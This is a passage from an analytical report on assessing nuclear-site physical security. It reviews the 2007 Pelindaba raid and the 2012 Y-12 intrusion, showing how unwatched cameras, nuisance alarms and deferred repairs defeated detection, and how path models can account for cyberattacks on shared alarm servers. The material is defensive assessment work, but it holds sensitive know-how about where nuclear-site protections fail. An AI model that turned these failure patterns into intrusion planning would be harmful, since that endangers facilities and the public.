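The method has five steps. The analyst first groups people by what they can enter or log in to, including computer systems. The analyst then marks every target on a model of the site, down to the panels that carry alarm signals, and drops any route on which an insider would need an outsider's methods. Next, the analyst works outward from each target, reviewing first the technical protections and then the procedures: who approves access, what stops one person from acting alone, and which accounting checks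 would reveal a loss. Finally, the site applies the same protections to all similar targets, so that one alarm panel isn't easier to reach than the rest.

Duggan and Scharmer have a good case against the absolute numbers, because the handbook's error rates describe people who overlook honest mistakes, whereas a thief tries to hide the loss. A real check might therefore have a detection probability much lower than 0.90. Testing can help only a little. A manager could secretly move an item and see whether the daily check finds it, but, as with force-on-force exercises, would need 29 successes in a row to support a figure of 0.90. Staff who discovered the first test would be more alert for the next 28, and 29 tests of one careful employee would not measure how well a summer replacement does the check.

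Their own method, however, can show that a vault lacks a second checker but doesn't let a manager compare adding one with buying a better scale or taking inventory more often. The comparisons in Durán and Wyss's model depend much less on the exact error rates. Moving a check from the thief to an honest colleague helps whether that colleague notices 90% of losses or 20%, and repeating a check helps less when the same person always does it. These conclusions are reliable enough for deciding who should do which check, but the 0.009 chance of losing the material is too uncertain to use in deciding whether the site is well protected.

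## What did the intrusions at Pelindaba and Y-12 show?

An analyst can choose how well the sensors work and how soon the guards arrive at an invented site, but at a real one both depend on people and maintenance, and the model's figures may be years out of date. Two intrusions provide rare evidence of how protection works at real sites. In November 2007, armed men broke into Pelindaba, South Africa's main nuclear research center. In July 2012, three peace activists reached the building where Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium. Neither group got to any nuclear material, but at both sites a working camera had the intruders in view and nobody noticed them.

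### Pelindaba, November 2007

Pelindaba was once the center of a secret program that built six nuclear bombs. South Africa later dismantled the bombs but kept the uranium in a basement vault. According to *The assault on Pelindaba*, by the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organization, the vault held enough uranium in 2015 for at least six bombs more powerful than the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The state-owned South African Nuclear Energy Corporation (Necsa) runs the site.

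Shortly after midnight on 8 November, four armed men got through the electrified fence on the eastern side. CBS News' *Nuke Facility Raid An Inside Job?* (2008) reports that one of them took about 20 minutes to get through, then disabled an alarm and cut power to the fence. A camera recorded the men, but the guards who should have been watching the screens didn't report them.

The four walked three-quarters of a mile to the emergency control center, whose staff monitor alarms and respond to emergencies. Harvard researcher Micah Zenko wrote in *A Nuclear Site Is Breached*, an opinion piece reposted by Almendron, that they spent 45 minutes inside undetected. This roughly fits the account of Anton Gerber, an emergency officer who heard a noise in the building just after one o'clock. Gerber was off duty and was keeping his fiancée, Ria Meiring, company because she had taken a colleague's shift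 at short notice.

Gerber says he phoned the security office as the men came down the passage, though the Center for Public Integrity reports that Meiring made the call. The men beat Gerber, shot him in the chest, held a gun to Meiring's head and then fled. Accounts differ on whether they stole a computer or left it behind.

Another armed group tried to get in on the western side at about the same time. AFP's *Armed gangs target SAfrican nuclear facility* (2007) reported that this group fled when a guard opened fire. In CBS News' version, the gunmen fired on the guard.

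The most important disagreement is over how long the guards took to reach the control center. Gerber says they should have needed about three minutes. CBS News saw a phone log showing 24 minutes between the call and the guards' arrival. Rob Adam, Necsa's chief executive at the time, first said it took "a couple of minutes" and then, when pressed, said only that it was less than 24. The gunfight on the western side could have delayed some of the guards.

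In a path model, the most serious failure came earlier, at the fence. If a guard had reported the men as soon as they were inside, the response force would have had about 45 minutes to meet them before they reached the control center, so even a 24-minute response would have been fast enough. The camera was well placed, early on the path and before a long walk, but its P_D was zero because nobody was watching it.

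The men were already in the building when someone first telephoned, so even guards three minutes away could not have kept them out of the control room. If the control room was their only target, P_I was zero whether the guards needed three minutes or 24. If they meant to go on to the vault, the guards' response time could have determined whether they reached it. The raid ended because Gerber, an off-duty employee who happened to be visiting, fought back and somebody made a phone call. A path model would not have counted his presence as part of the site's protection.

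### The evidence for inside help

The men almost certainly knew a good deal about the site. Necsa said they had prior knowledge of its security measures, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in*. They went straight to the controls for the fence, and at the fire station next to the control center they found a hidden latch they needed. William Tobey, a senior US nuclear security official at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the latch helped convince him an insider had taken part.

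Adam hired a private investigator, who finished a 98-page report in March 2009. Necsa has never released it, but people who know its contents told the Center for Public Integrity that the investigator concluded the raiders had special training and relied on inside help. He used phone records, interviews and polygraph tests to identify two suspects and several possible accomplices, but two South African sources said the police never questioned them. The report is the most detailed evidence of inside help, but it is hard to assess because outsiders know it only through anonymous descriptions, and polygraph results are weak support for an accusation.

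The raiders' knowledge of the site doesn't prove that an insider helped them on the night, because a former employee or a contractor could have described the fence controls and the fire station months earlier. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, thinks the raiders' confidence suggests that somebody inside had promised to keep the alarms quiet and the guards slow. Carelessness would explain the same facts. South Africa's nuclear regulator said its evidence pointed to negligence by some of the security staff, according to *No threat to reactor* (2008), a report in the South African newspaper Sowetan.

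The staffing that night is also ambiguous evidence of inside help. The scheduled supervisor used a wheelchair, so the raiders may have picked that night because they expected little resistance. But he had swapped his shift, and they seemed surprised that somebody was on the phone. An accomplice who knew the schedule might have missed the change, or the raiders might not have known the schedule at all.

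A passive insider therefore seems likely, and an active one possible but unproven. Whether anybody helped on the night matters less for the path analysis than for the police investigation, because the camera's P_D falls to zero whether a guard ignores the screen for a bribe or out of boredom. The regulator recommended rotating the control room staff, which could help against either.

### Was the uranium the target?

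Necsa's account of the motive changed. Its first statement described an armed robbery, as World Nuclear News' *Armed robbery at Pelindaba* (2007) reported the next day. A few days later, Adam told a news agency that the two break-ins must have been coordinated, though he had no evidence yet. He later told CBS News that the raid was "random criminality" by one technically skilled man and some friends, and Necsa's general manager said the company didn't think the two groups were related. South African ministers and diplomats have also called the raid a burglary.

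Bunn finds this absurd. He argues that nobody breaks through a 10,000-volt fence to steal a phone, and that two armed teams are unlikely to have arrived at the same time by chance. The uranium was the most valuable thing on the site, so he would assume the teams wanted it until somebody proved otherwise. The private investigator also thought the uranium was the probable target.

A third possible explanation is that China organized the break-ins to steal reactor technology. Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables* (2015) published a leaked South African intelligence briefing from 2009 that reported this suspicion. Pelindaba was to make fuel for a new type of reactor, and China had a rival project. The published passages give little evidence for the suspicion, but they show that part of the government doubted the government's public account of a burglary.

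The raiders went to the control center and never reached the vault, which fits all three explanations. Uranium thieves might have gone to the control center to interfere with the site's response, burglars to take computers, and spies to take the data on them. Adam also argued that sophisticated terrorists would have killed Gerber. That is weak evidence, since the raiders shot him in the chest and the bullet narrowly missed his spine.

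A team from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Pelindaba in January 2008 and found no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas had been under threat, UN News reported in *No evidence of risk at trespassed South Africa nuclear plant* (2008). This supports Necsa's claim that the men never got near the uranium, but it doesn't establish what they wanted. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the South African government had to approve the agency's statement before it was published.

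The intruders' motive remains unknown. Bunn's assumption is still the right one for designing the site's protection, because planning for burglars would leave the vault exposed if he is correct. But the assumption shouldn't be treated as a finding about these men.

### Y-12, July 2012

The Y-12 intrusion is much better documented. Contractors run the plant for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy (DOE). At about 4:20 a.m. on 28 July 2012, Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two Army veterans, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed, cut their way to the uranium storage building. The main account is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), which appeared a month later.

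The three got through an outer fence with no sensors, on a ridge, and then three sensor-equipped fences around the building. The table compares what should have happened next with what did.

| Function | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensors raise an alarm at the inner fences | Several alarms went off, and guards knew about them at once |
| Assessment | An officer checks a fixed camera or looks outside | The fixed camera had been out of service for about six months. One officer used a movable camera and missed the intruders in its picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking out |
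| Delay | Barriers slow the intruders while guards travel | NNSA had dropped plans for an extra barrier before the building was finished in 2008 |
| Response | Guards arrive within one or two minutes | Nobody sent an officer promptly. The first to arrive noticed the intruders only when they walked up to his car to surrender |

At the building, the three painted slogans, hung banners, splashed blood and sang hymns, according to the appeals court opinion in *United States of America v. Michael R. Walli* (FindLaw). They also beat on the wall with a hammer. Officers heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance, because workers often arrived in the dark without notice. Site officials replied that they had a process for approving such work, and the DOE Office of Inspector General could not reconcile the two accounts.

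The exact timeline is classified. Daniel Poneman, then deputy secretary of energy, gave the expected response time of one or two minutes in testimony published in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). He said that guards who reacted properly to the alarms would have arrived before the intruders could do anything to the wall. The actual response was clearly slower, but the public record doesn't show by how much.

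The officer who arrived did not take control. He left his weapon holstered, failed to protect it from the intruders and let them take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor secured the scene later. A path model that counts the first guard's arrival as an interruption would have overstated the site's protection here.

### How nuisance alarms reduce detection

Y-12's guards received far too many false alarms, which have no outside cause, and nuisance alarms, which have a harmless cause such as an animal touching a fence. Gregory Friedman, the department's inspector general, told the House hearing that squirrels and other "critters" had helped make the guards somewhat numb to alarms.

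Suppose an alarm station receives 100 alarms a day, and a real intruder causes one alarm every ten years. Over those ten years, a guard who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 364,999 times out of 365,000. Without a test, nobody would find out that the guard had stopped checking until an intruder came.

The site had made this worse while trying to improve its security. It was installing Argus, a new alarm and access control system that cost more than $50 million, but kept the old sensors and wiring because of budget limits. Argus was more sensitive than the system it replaced. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25% when Argus came into use.

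More sensitive equipment can therefore lower P_D, which counts an alarm only if somebody judges it genuine. Suppose an old sensor reacts to 80% of intruders and guards properly check 90% of its alarms, so P_D is 0.72. A new sensor reacts to 95% of intruders, but it goes off so often that guards properly check only 60% of its alarms. P_D falls to 0.57, although a test of the sensor alone would show an improvement.

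Disbelief also reduces the benefit of having several sensors. If three fences each have sensors that react to 90% of intruders, at least one sensor will react 99.9% of the time. If guards take only 30% of alarms seriously and judge each alarm separately, the chance of detection falls to 61%. If one guard decides once for the whole night, with a 30% chance of believing the alarms, it falls to 30%. Extra fences would barely help that site, because the chance of detection can't exceed 30% while the same guard judges every alarm this way.

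These figures are invented, because nobody has published the share of alarms that Y-12's guards checked properly. But they match the order of events there better than a model of sensors alone, in which the intruders would have been very unlikely to get past three fences with sensors.

### Broken equipment and its substitutes

The broken camera was meant to let guards quickly check alarms they doubted. DOE required sites to start repairing critical security equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12 had put its cameras in a lower category that allowed repairs to wait. Pantex, another weapons plant, classed its cameras as critical.

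The repairs were simple. Glenn Podonsky, the department's security chief, told the hearing that one camera took 24 hours to fix and another needed only a tripped circuit breaker reset. But maintenance workers were busy installing the new alarm system, and the backlog of repairs grew. In routine tests, staff checked only that a device was sending a signal, so they did not discover that one of its detection features had stopped working. The DOE Office of Inspector General judged that this feature would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone.

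While equipment is broken, a site can use a compensating measure, such as sending an officer to check what set off an alarm. This is sensible for a day or two. At Y-12, such measures went on so long that federal officials worried they could become permanent. The officials also told investigators they could not push the contractor to make repairs as long as it had identified the faults and had compensating measures in place.

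Using an officer in place of the camera takes time as well as staff. In the pump example, the guards need 120 seconds to respond, and an alarm at the outer door gives them 224. If the camera is broken and an officer must spend two minutes driving over to look before anyone else sets off, the response takes 240 seconds. The alarm at the outer door then comes too late, and P_I falls from 0.64 to 0.10, even though every sensor works and the officer follows the procedure exactly. A report that listed the camera as "compensated" would hide nearly all of that loss.

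Y-12 was relying on patrols because its technology was broken, but it was also reducing the number of officers available for them. After NNSA told the site in December 2011 to plan for a smaller security budget, the guard contractor ended nightly patrols inside the area and cut the number of roving patrols. NNSA officials attributed the reductions partly to new and better technology.

Each of these decisions may have looked tolerable on its own, like the open door and the slower guards at the pump site. Contractor and federal officials received a daily list of degraded equipment, but the DOE Office of Inspector General found that they never assessed the outages' combined effect. Guards weren't told at the start of a shift which equipment was down, and often found out when they tried to use it.

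### Would honest inputs have predicted the failures?

Whether path analysis would have predicted the outcome at Y-12 depends on which inputs the analyst considered honest. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, the department's security office assessed the alarm system and found a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general's office did not disagree, but pointed out that the review covered only the alarms. The sensors did detect the protesters. An analyst who used the May assessment for P_D would have relied on a recent, official figure and still predicted the wrong outcome.

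A more careful analyst could have done much better with information the site already had. The daily equipment list showed the broken camera, and managers knew about the patrol cuts and the nuisance alarms. Podonsky's office had reported serious problems after a 2008 inspection, and he testified that the site fixed them in 2009 but let the improvements deteriorate over the next two years. A model that included those facts would probably have shown that the approach to the storage building was weak, because every sensor along it depended on the same few people believing an alarm and going outside.

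The analyst would still have had to guess the probability that guards would check an alarm. A low figure is easier to choose now that we know one officer silenced an alarm without looking. Before the break-in, 0.3 would have seemed insulting to a guard force that its supervisors rated highly. An analyst could defend such a figure by setting off alarms without notice and measuring how often the guards check them. Guards in an announced exercise expect an attack, so they take every alarm seriously.

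At Pelindaba, the known failures would have been even easier to measure. A supervisor could have walked into the monitoring room at night to see whether anybody was watching, or called for help from the control center and timed the response. An analyst who found unwatched screens and a 24-minute response would have calculated a very low P_I for the path to the control center, provided the control center was on the list of targets. An analyst who followed Duggan and Scharmer's advice to treat the alarm station as a target would have included it, but one interested only in uranium might have drawn only the paths to the vault.

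The two sites thus failed at slightly different points. The weak assumption at Pelindaba was that somebody would see what the camera showed. At Y-12, where guards did receive the alarms, it was that they would treat them as real. The arithmetic of the path model does not seem to be at fault in either case.

Neither break-in tested the inner defenses. Poneman said there were many more layers between Y-12's fences and the uranium, and the protesters had brought hammers and paint, not tools that could open the vault. Pelindaba's vault had further fences, cameras and locks in front of it. A former US intelligence official told the Center for Public Integrity that the raiders there "could have gotten the stuff" if they had been more determined, but Waldo Stumpf, a former head of South Africa's nuclear program, said there was no way into the vault. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the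 site's figures for delay and response.

The two cases also can't show how common such failures are or what P_D is at an average site. Both became famous because the intruders got in, and nobody has published a count of the attempts that guards stopped at the fence. Nor do the cases prove that a better calculation would have prevented either intrusion. Officials at Y-12 knew that cameras were broken and didn't fix them, so they might have ignored a low P_I as well.

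### Did the repairs last?

Security at Y-12 changed quickly after the intrusion. NNSA shut down the plant's nuclear operations for 15 days, according to the Sixth Circuit's *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015). The site repaired its cameras, reclassified them as critical, added patrols and barriers, and retrained its staff. The Department of Energy put the guards and the security equipment, which separate companies had managed for years, under one contractor. Poneman told a later hearing that the department had ended the guard company's contract and removed senior managers (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex*, 2013).

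The guard company also fired Kirk Garland, an officer with 30 years' experience at weapons sites. *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, by the watchdog group POGO, argues that he was the only person who did his job, because he apprehended the intruders. That judgment is too generous given the response investigators described, but firing him would not have repaired any cameras or reduced the number of false alarms.

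The department began testing sites with little or no notice, which should give better estimates of how guards behave. An inspection of Y-12 after the break-in soon showed the need for this. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that an inspector saw a copy of the next day's knowledge test for guards in the patrol vehicle of the official escorting him. The inspectors suspended testing and rewrote the test. Investigators had already reported in 2004 that two members of the guard force had seen computer simulations of four test scenarios in advance.

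Some of the technical repairs were less durable. One camera failed again within days. Poneman told Congress in September 2012 that the site had greatly reduced its false and nuisance alarms, but the DOE Office of Inspector General found that they made up, on average, more than 35% of the alarms operators handled from May 2012 through July 2014. The break-in happened in the third of those 27 months, so the high average mostly describes the period after the first fixes.

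Operators told the auditors that these alarms kept distracting them. The site had not replaced all the old sensors, and nearly half of the significant problems with the new system's maps remained. A review commissioned by the site estimated that a full solution would cost about $300 million, though NNSA said the true cost was unknown. Until the money arrived, officials planned to make up for the faults with extra staff. Three years after the break-in, Y-12 was still relying on a compensating measure, though it was now paying for the staff to carry it out.

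At the 2013 hearing, Representative Diana DeGette described a familiar cycle in which an incident leads to a burst of reform, a period with no incidents follows, the sites complain about oversight, and the rules loosen until the next incident. Y-12's history between the 2008 inspection and the 2012 break-in fits her description. By the 2015 audit, the cameras worked and there were more guards, so the audit doesn't show a complete relapse, but it does show that the cause of the guards' disbelief remained after the scandal.

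At Pelindaba, Necsa suspended several security staff, including a manager, and the two camera operators lost their jobs. The regulator ordered more patrols, better visibility around the site and a full review of security. Necsa later spent $1.4 million on a new perimeter fence and on strengthening the control center. The United States offered $8 million toward further upgrades, which South Africa accepted only after Washington threatened to withhold reactor fuel, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

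Intruders tried again on 28 April 2012 and failed. An opposition politician complained, in a statement carried by allAfrica's *South Africa*, that the regulator did not hear about the attempt until 1 June. He counted it as the third breach in seven years. The attempt may have failed because the new defenses worked or because these intruders were less capable than those of 2007, but too few details are public to tell.

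In 2014, a reporter from the Center for Public Integrity visited Pelindaba twice within a few days. Visitors were supposed to pass a fingerprint scanner that the United States had helped pay for. On both visits the scanner was out of order, and a guard waved him through the vehicle entrance instead.

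## How is a cyberattack on alarms and access control put into a path model?

An analyst can include a cyberattack in a path model by changing only the values it affects, without describing the hacking. For example, Pelindaba's broken fingerprint scanner looks the same in the model as one that a hacker has switched off, because in both cases one layer of the site no longer checks who comes in.

In *The Treatment of Blended Attacks in Nuclear Security Effectiveness Assessments*, Snell and Rivers recommend treating the cyberattack as an additional insider with some access and authority who can help outsiders or human insiders. The earlier calculations for an open door or a disabled sensor then apply unchanged. But a computer network may control far more equipment than any one employee can reach, and a hacked alarm system may keep showing its operators normal conditions.

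### Which value does each function support?

In *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (2005), Gordon and Wyss give each step of detection its own probability: sensing the intruder, transmitting the alarm and assessing it. If the steps are independent, P_D is the product of the three probabilities. Suppose a sensor reacts to 95% of intruders, 99% of its signals arrive, and operators with a working camera accept 90% of real alarms. P_D is then 0.85. If the operators lose the camera and accept only half of the real alarms, P_D falls to 0.47, even though the sensor is unaffected.

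| Digital function | Values in the path model | What happens if the site loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | P_D at one fence, door or room | That sensor raises no alarm |
| Alarm transmission | P_D for every sensor on the same line | Alarms don't reach the alarm station |
| Alarm display | P_D for every sensor on the display | Operators don't see the alarms |
| Video assessment | P_D, sometimes response time | Operators dismiss real alarms, or send an officer to look |
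| Entry control | Delay and P_D at a door | The door may open without a check |
| Guard communication | P_C, response time, sometimes P_N | Guards set off late, or too few of them come |

The analyst has to check what each device does when it fails. An electronic lock that fails open no longer delays the adversary, while one that fails shut still does but may also delay the guards.

A cyberattack can lengthen the delay between an alarm and the guards' departure. For a simulated reactor site, *Defensive Cybersecurity Architecture Design Using Force-on-Force Cyber-Physical Modeling* (Maccarone, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) allows the alarm station 10 seconds to process the first report, the commander 5 seconds to decide, and the officers up to 10 seconds to confirm their orders, for a total of up to 25 seconds when every system is working. At the pump site, an alarm at the outer door leaves the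 guards 104 seconds to spare. If an attack on their communications delays them by more than that, P_I falls from 0.64 to 0.10, even though the sensors still work.

### Lost functions and false information

A false picture of an empty corridor is worse than a dark screen, because an operator whose screen goes dark knows that something is wrong. *A Cyber-Capability Model for Compromise of I&C System Functions at Nuclear Facilities*, by Li, Rowland and Hewes, uses an IAEA list that ranks the possible outcomes of an attack on a plant's control systems from best to worst: no effect, failure, misbehavior that people can observe, and an alteration that nobody observes.

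The same ranking makes sense for alarms. Suppose an attack disables the pump site's outer-door sensor and the operators notice. They post an officer at the door, who has a 0.5 chance of detecting the attackers and raising the alarm, and P_I falls from 0.64 to 0.55. If the system keeps reporting that the sensor is healthy, nobody posts an officer, and P_I falls to 0.10. "Sensor lost" could describe either case, so an analyst who enters it has to specify which one it means.

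*Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system under a cyber-physical attack* (Tavares, Albuquerque and Giozza, 2022) models false video at a hypothetical research reactor by lowering the detection probability, P_D, at a double fence from 0.8 to 0.02 and leaving the response time unchanged. False alarms might need a different change, because they could send guards to the wrong side of the site and lengthen the response to the real intrusion. They could also lead operators to distrust the system, as nuisance alarms did at Y-12.

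Li and colleagues expect attackers with only general computing skills to cause failures most often and unobserved alterations, the worst outcome, rarely. They expect unobserved alterations mainly from attackers who also understand industrial control equipment and the details of the plant's process. These are qualitative judgments about unprotected control systems, but something similar probably holds for an alarm station, because an attacker needs to know what the operators normally see to create a convincing false picture. An insider could supply that knowledge.

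Unobserved alterations also weaken a common way of deciding what to protect, which is to ask what would happen if each system stopped working. In *Application of a Simplified Process to Identify and Manage Sensitive Digital Assets*, Rowland, Sladek and colleagues explain that an attack can leave a system in an indeterminate state, where nobody can guarantee what it will do. They therefore add a check based on what a particular attacker could credibly achieve. They admit that this check is less accurate than the analysis of functions because both the attacker and the scenario are uncertain.

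### How PACRAT joins a building to its network

To change the right values together, the analyst needs to know which computers control which protections, and where an attacker could reach those computers. An adversary sequence diagram shows doors and walls but leaves out the network. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) developed a tool that includes both, the Physical and Cyber Risk Analysis Tool (PACRAT). *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* (MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, 2013) describes the prototype.

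PACRAT covers four modes of attack. In a physical-only attack, intruders get past doors, fences and walls, while a cyber-only attack stays on the network. In a physical-enabled cyber attack, intruders enter a building to get at a computer. In a cyber-enabled physical attack, a hacker weakens alarms or locks to help intruders on the ground. All four were relevant to PACRAT's first test case, an electrical substation, because attackers could open the target switch either by hand or by computer.

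A separate PNNL paper with almost the same title, *Cyber / Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, describes blended attacks in which attackers begin in one domain, cyber or physical, to change something in the other, back out, and then use the weakened defenses to get further in. These attacks don't follow the steady inward movement that ordinary path analysis tends to assume.

*Using Discrete Event Simulation to Model Attacker Interactions* (Perkins and Muller, 2015) describes a model that represents an attack route on two linked maps. On the building map, the points are rooms and outdoor areas, and the lines between them are doorways, corridors and open ground. On the network map, the points are zones of the computer system, and the lines are connections between them. Safeguards are placed on the lines of both maps, and each safeguard has a detection probability and a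 delay.

Lines between the maps run only from the building to the network, since a person in a server room can use a terminal there, but gaining access to a computer doesn't physically move anyone into the building. Instead, when the simulated attacker gains control of a security computer, the program lowers the detection or delay provided by the safeguards that depend on it. Those safeguards stay weakened for the rest of the attack.

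PACRAT runs the attack many times with random variation and records which routes succeed most often. The attacker can favor stealth or speed, or begin with stealth and switch to speed once detected, much like the well-informed attackers in the older multipath tools. The analyst represents an insider by starting the attacker inside the building or network.

In Perkins and Muller's simulation, guards respond to alarms from physical safeguards, and defenders respond to alarms from network safeguards by closing the affected connections. The defenders win if the response is complete before the attacker reaches the target. That rule seems generous to the defenders in a blended attack, because closing a connection won't stop intruders who are already in the building and may not restore sensors the hacker has altered. Perkins and Muller acknowledge that the model needs better cyber responses.

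The values for digital safeguards are also poorly supported. MacDonald and colleagues say that analysts have tested physical safeguards for detection and delay, but that comparable data for cyber safeguards are not widely available. Their sample figures are notional. In these figures, a firewall takes twice as long to pass in a fast attack as in a stealthy one, while Perkins and Muller describe the reverse as usual. PACRAT's map of dependencies is therefore more reliable than any probability calculated from such figures. RhinoCorps, a small company that makes assessment software, licensed PACRAT in 2016, according to PNNL's *DHS S&T announces new cybersecurity risk analysis tool on the commercial market* (2016).

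### Three sensors on one server

A shared computer can break the assumption that sensors fail independently, by disabling several at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Suppose a site has three sensors, each with a P_D of 0.9, and an alarm from any one of them gives the guards enough time to respond. The table shows how P_I depends on the way the sensors fail.

| How the sensors can fail | P_I | Attackers' chance of avoiding interruption |
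|---|---|---|
| They always work normally | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Each has an independent 0.2 chance of being disabled | 0.978 | 1 in 46 |
| All three depend on one server, which attackers have a 0.2 chance of compromising | 0.799 | 1 in 5 |
| Two share a server and the third has its own, each with an independent 0.2 chance of compromise | 0.942 | 1 in 17 |

If the sensors fail independently, each has an effective P_D of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The chance that all three miss is 0.28³, about 0.022, so P_I is 0.978. If they share one server, all three work 80% of the time and all fail the other 20%, so P_I is 0.8 × 0.999, or 0.799. An analyst who knew each sensor's failure rate but not that the sensors shared a server would report 0.978 and underestimate the attackers' chance of success by a factor of nine.

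Adding a fourth sensor to the same server would raise P_I only from 0.799 to 0.800, because P_I can't exceed the chance that the server isn't compromised. Halving the chance of compromise would raise it to 0.899. Moving one of the original sensors to a separate server instead would raise it to 0.942, provided that the two servers don't share a password, a supplier or a software flaw that would let attackers compromise both.

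MacDonald and colleagues found this benefit in one system they assessed. It was much more secure than its operators had thought, because its alarms and access control were separate. An attacker who unlocked the doors would still have faced working alarms.

### Bounding and expected value

Gordon and Wyss compared two ways of combining a cyberattack with EASI. Both start with P_EC, the probability that the computer defenses keep the hacker out. Gordon and Wyss assume that the attackers know whether the cyberattack worked before they start the physical attack, and that success lets them defeat everything the network controls. They also assume that guards who arrive in time always win, so P_E equals P_I.

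In the expected value approach, the analyst multiplies each detection probability and delay that the network controls by P_EC, the probability that the computer defenses hold, then runs EASI once. In Gordon and Wyss's example, a fence has a detection probability (P_D) of 0.3 and takes one minute to cross. If P_EC is 0.25, the analyst enters a P_D of 0.075 and a delay of 15 seconds.

The bounding approach sets the affected values to zero and runs EASI on what is left. The result, P_EP, is the site's effectiveness against the physical attack after a successful hack. The analyst then combines it with the chance that the hack fails:

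P_E = 1 − (1 − P_EP) × (1 − P_EC)

The analyst also runs EASI on the undamaged site and takes the lower of the two results, because the attackers can choose not to hack. If there are several networks, the analyst repeats the calculation for each one and for combinations of them. In *Identifying and Defeating Blended Cyber-Physical Security Threats*, Wyss, Sholander and colleagues describe the attackers' decision as whether the better chance of success justifies the extra risk and complexity.

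Gordon and Wyss preferred bounding mainly because it shows what happens when a protection disappears completely. This lets a site see which protections matter most, and how strong its computer defenses must be before attackers would do better without hacking. The expected value approach doesn't show either, and Gordon and Wyss found that its estimates were sometimes more cautious than those from bounding and sometimes less. In *Critical Infrastructure Systems of Systems Assessment Methodology* (2006), DePoy, Phelan and colleagues abandoned the expected value approach for similar reasons. They found bounding more laborious but easier to explain to customers.

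In the shared-server example, the expected value approach substantially overstates the probability of detection. The server has a 0.8 chance of withstanding the attack, so the analyst multiplies each P_D by 0.8 and gets 0.978. This is the same figure as for sensors that fail independently, because the calculation ignores their shared dependence on the server. Bounding gives 0.8, close to the correct 0.799.

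Averaging can also hide a lost delay. Suppose the pump site's guards take 150 seconds to arrive and its inner door has an electronic lock. Under VEASI's rule, P_I is 0.64 with the lock working and 0.10 with it open. If a hacker has a 0.5 chance of opening the lock, the expected value approach halves the door's delay to 42 seconds. The guards can still arrive in time after an alarm at the outer door, so the analyst reports 0.64. But the lock would be either working or open, so P_I is equally likely to be 0.64 or 0.10.

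Bounding also has a weakness, because its formula counts a failed hack as a failed attack. Suppose the pump site's outer-door sensor depends on a network with a 0.7 chance of keeping hackers out. Without the sensor, P_I is 0.10, so the formula gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.73, for an attack that includes the hack. This is higher than the 0.64 for an attack without it, so the analyst would conclude that the attackers should skip the hack. At this site, hacking appears worthwhile only if the network has less than a 0.6 chance of keeping hackers out.

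But Wyss and colleagues acknowledge that attackers whose hack fails can still make a purely physical attack. If nobody notices the attempt, it costs them little to try. The correct figure is then an average of the two outcomes:

P_I = P_EC × P_I with everything working + (1 − P_EC) × P_I after a successful hack

For the pump site, this gives 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.478, compared with 0.64 from bounding. The formula also gives the correct 0.799 for the three sensors on one server. Bounding is more accurate when a failed hack alerts the site or discourages the attackers, so the analyst needs to know whether anyone would notice the attempt.

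### Can a cyberattack have a probability or a duration?

All of these formulas need a value for P_EC, and nobody has a good way to measure it. Gordon and Wyss chose theirs arbitrarily, to see how the two methods behaved. Engineers can break through several copies of a wall and time each attempt, and the next copy will probably take about as long. But exploiting a software flaw may work every time until the site repairs it, and never again. Success also depends on whether the attackers have found the flaw, which the site can't test.

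DePoy and colleagues concluded that they had too little data for ordinary probabilities, so they used ranges instead. They sorted attackers into six categories by skill, time, physical access and similar traits, and graded each of the site's computer defenses. Experts then judged how likely each category of attacker was to defeat each grade of defense, and the program combined these judgments along a route through the network.

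For a sample network, the calculated chance of stopping the second most capable category of attacker ranged from 0.12 to 0.68. If the pump site's outer-door sensor depended on that network, the averaging formula would give a P_I between 0.16 and 0.47. That range is too wide to judge whether a particular upgrade is worth its cost, but the site is weaker than its P_I of 0.64 suggests. The range rests on expert opinion, and DePoy and colleagues say that some of their values need further study.

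Duration is just as awkward. A hacker may prepare for months and then take no time at all during the attack. Those months help the guards only if something reveals the preparation. Snell and Rivers therefore divide the attack into a long, stealthy phase and a short, open one:

P_E(Total) = 1 − (1 − P_DS) × (1 − P_EO)

P_DS is the chance that the site detects the preparation, and P_EO is the site's effectiveness against the open attack after the preparation has weakened it. Tasks in the preparation phase do not need exact times, so a step can be as vague as waiting for the next shipment of material. Uncertain times in the open phase produce a range for P_EO instead of a single value.

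This formula resembles the one for bounding, but its first term is the chance that the site notices the hack instead of the chance that the hack fails. A hack that fails unnoticed therefore doesn't count as a success for the site, though the formula still assumes that the site acts on what it notices. If the pump site has a 0.3 chance of discovering tampering with its outer-door sensor, its total effectiveness is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.37, assuming that the guards win whenever they arrive in time. Better network monitoring would raise this figure without a new fence or faster guards. Snell and Rivers measure the difficulty and cost of the hack separately, because a site might reasonably worry more about an easy attack than about a slightly more damaging one that only a few governments could carry out.

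### Assuming that the hack succeeds

An analyst can avoid estimating P_EC by assuming the cyberattack succeeds and measuring its effect. Maccarone and colleagues did this for four sensor systems at their simulated site. They ran 600 simulated battles for each of the 16 combinations of working and disabled systems, and the defenders won between 16% and almost 100% of the battles, depending on the combination. They used the results to decide which systems should not share a security zone, a group of computers that trust one another. The simulated guards never realized they were under cyberattack, so the results describe sensor losses that go undetected.

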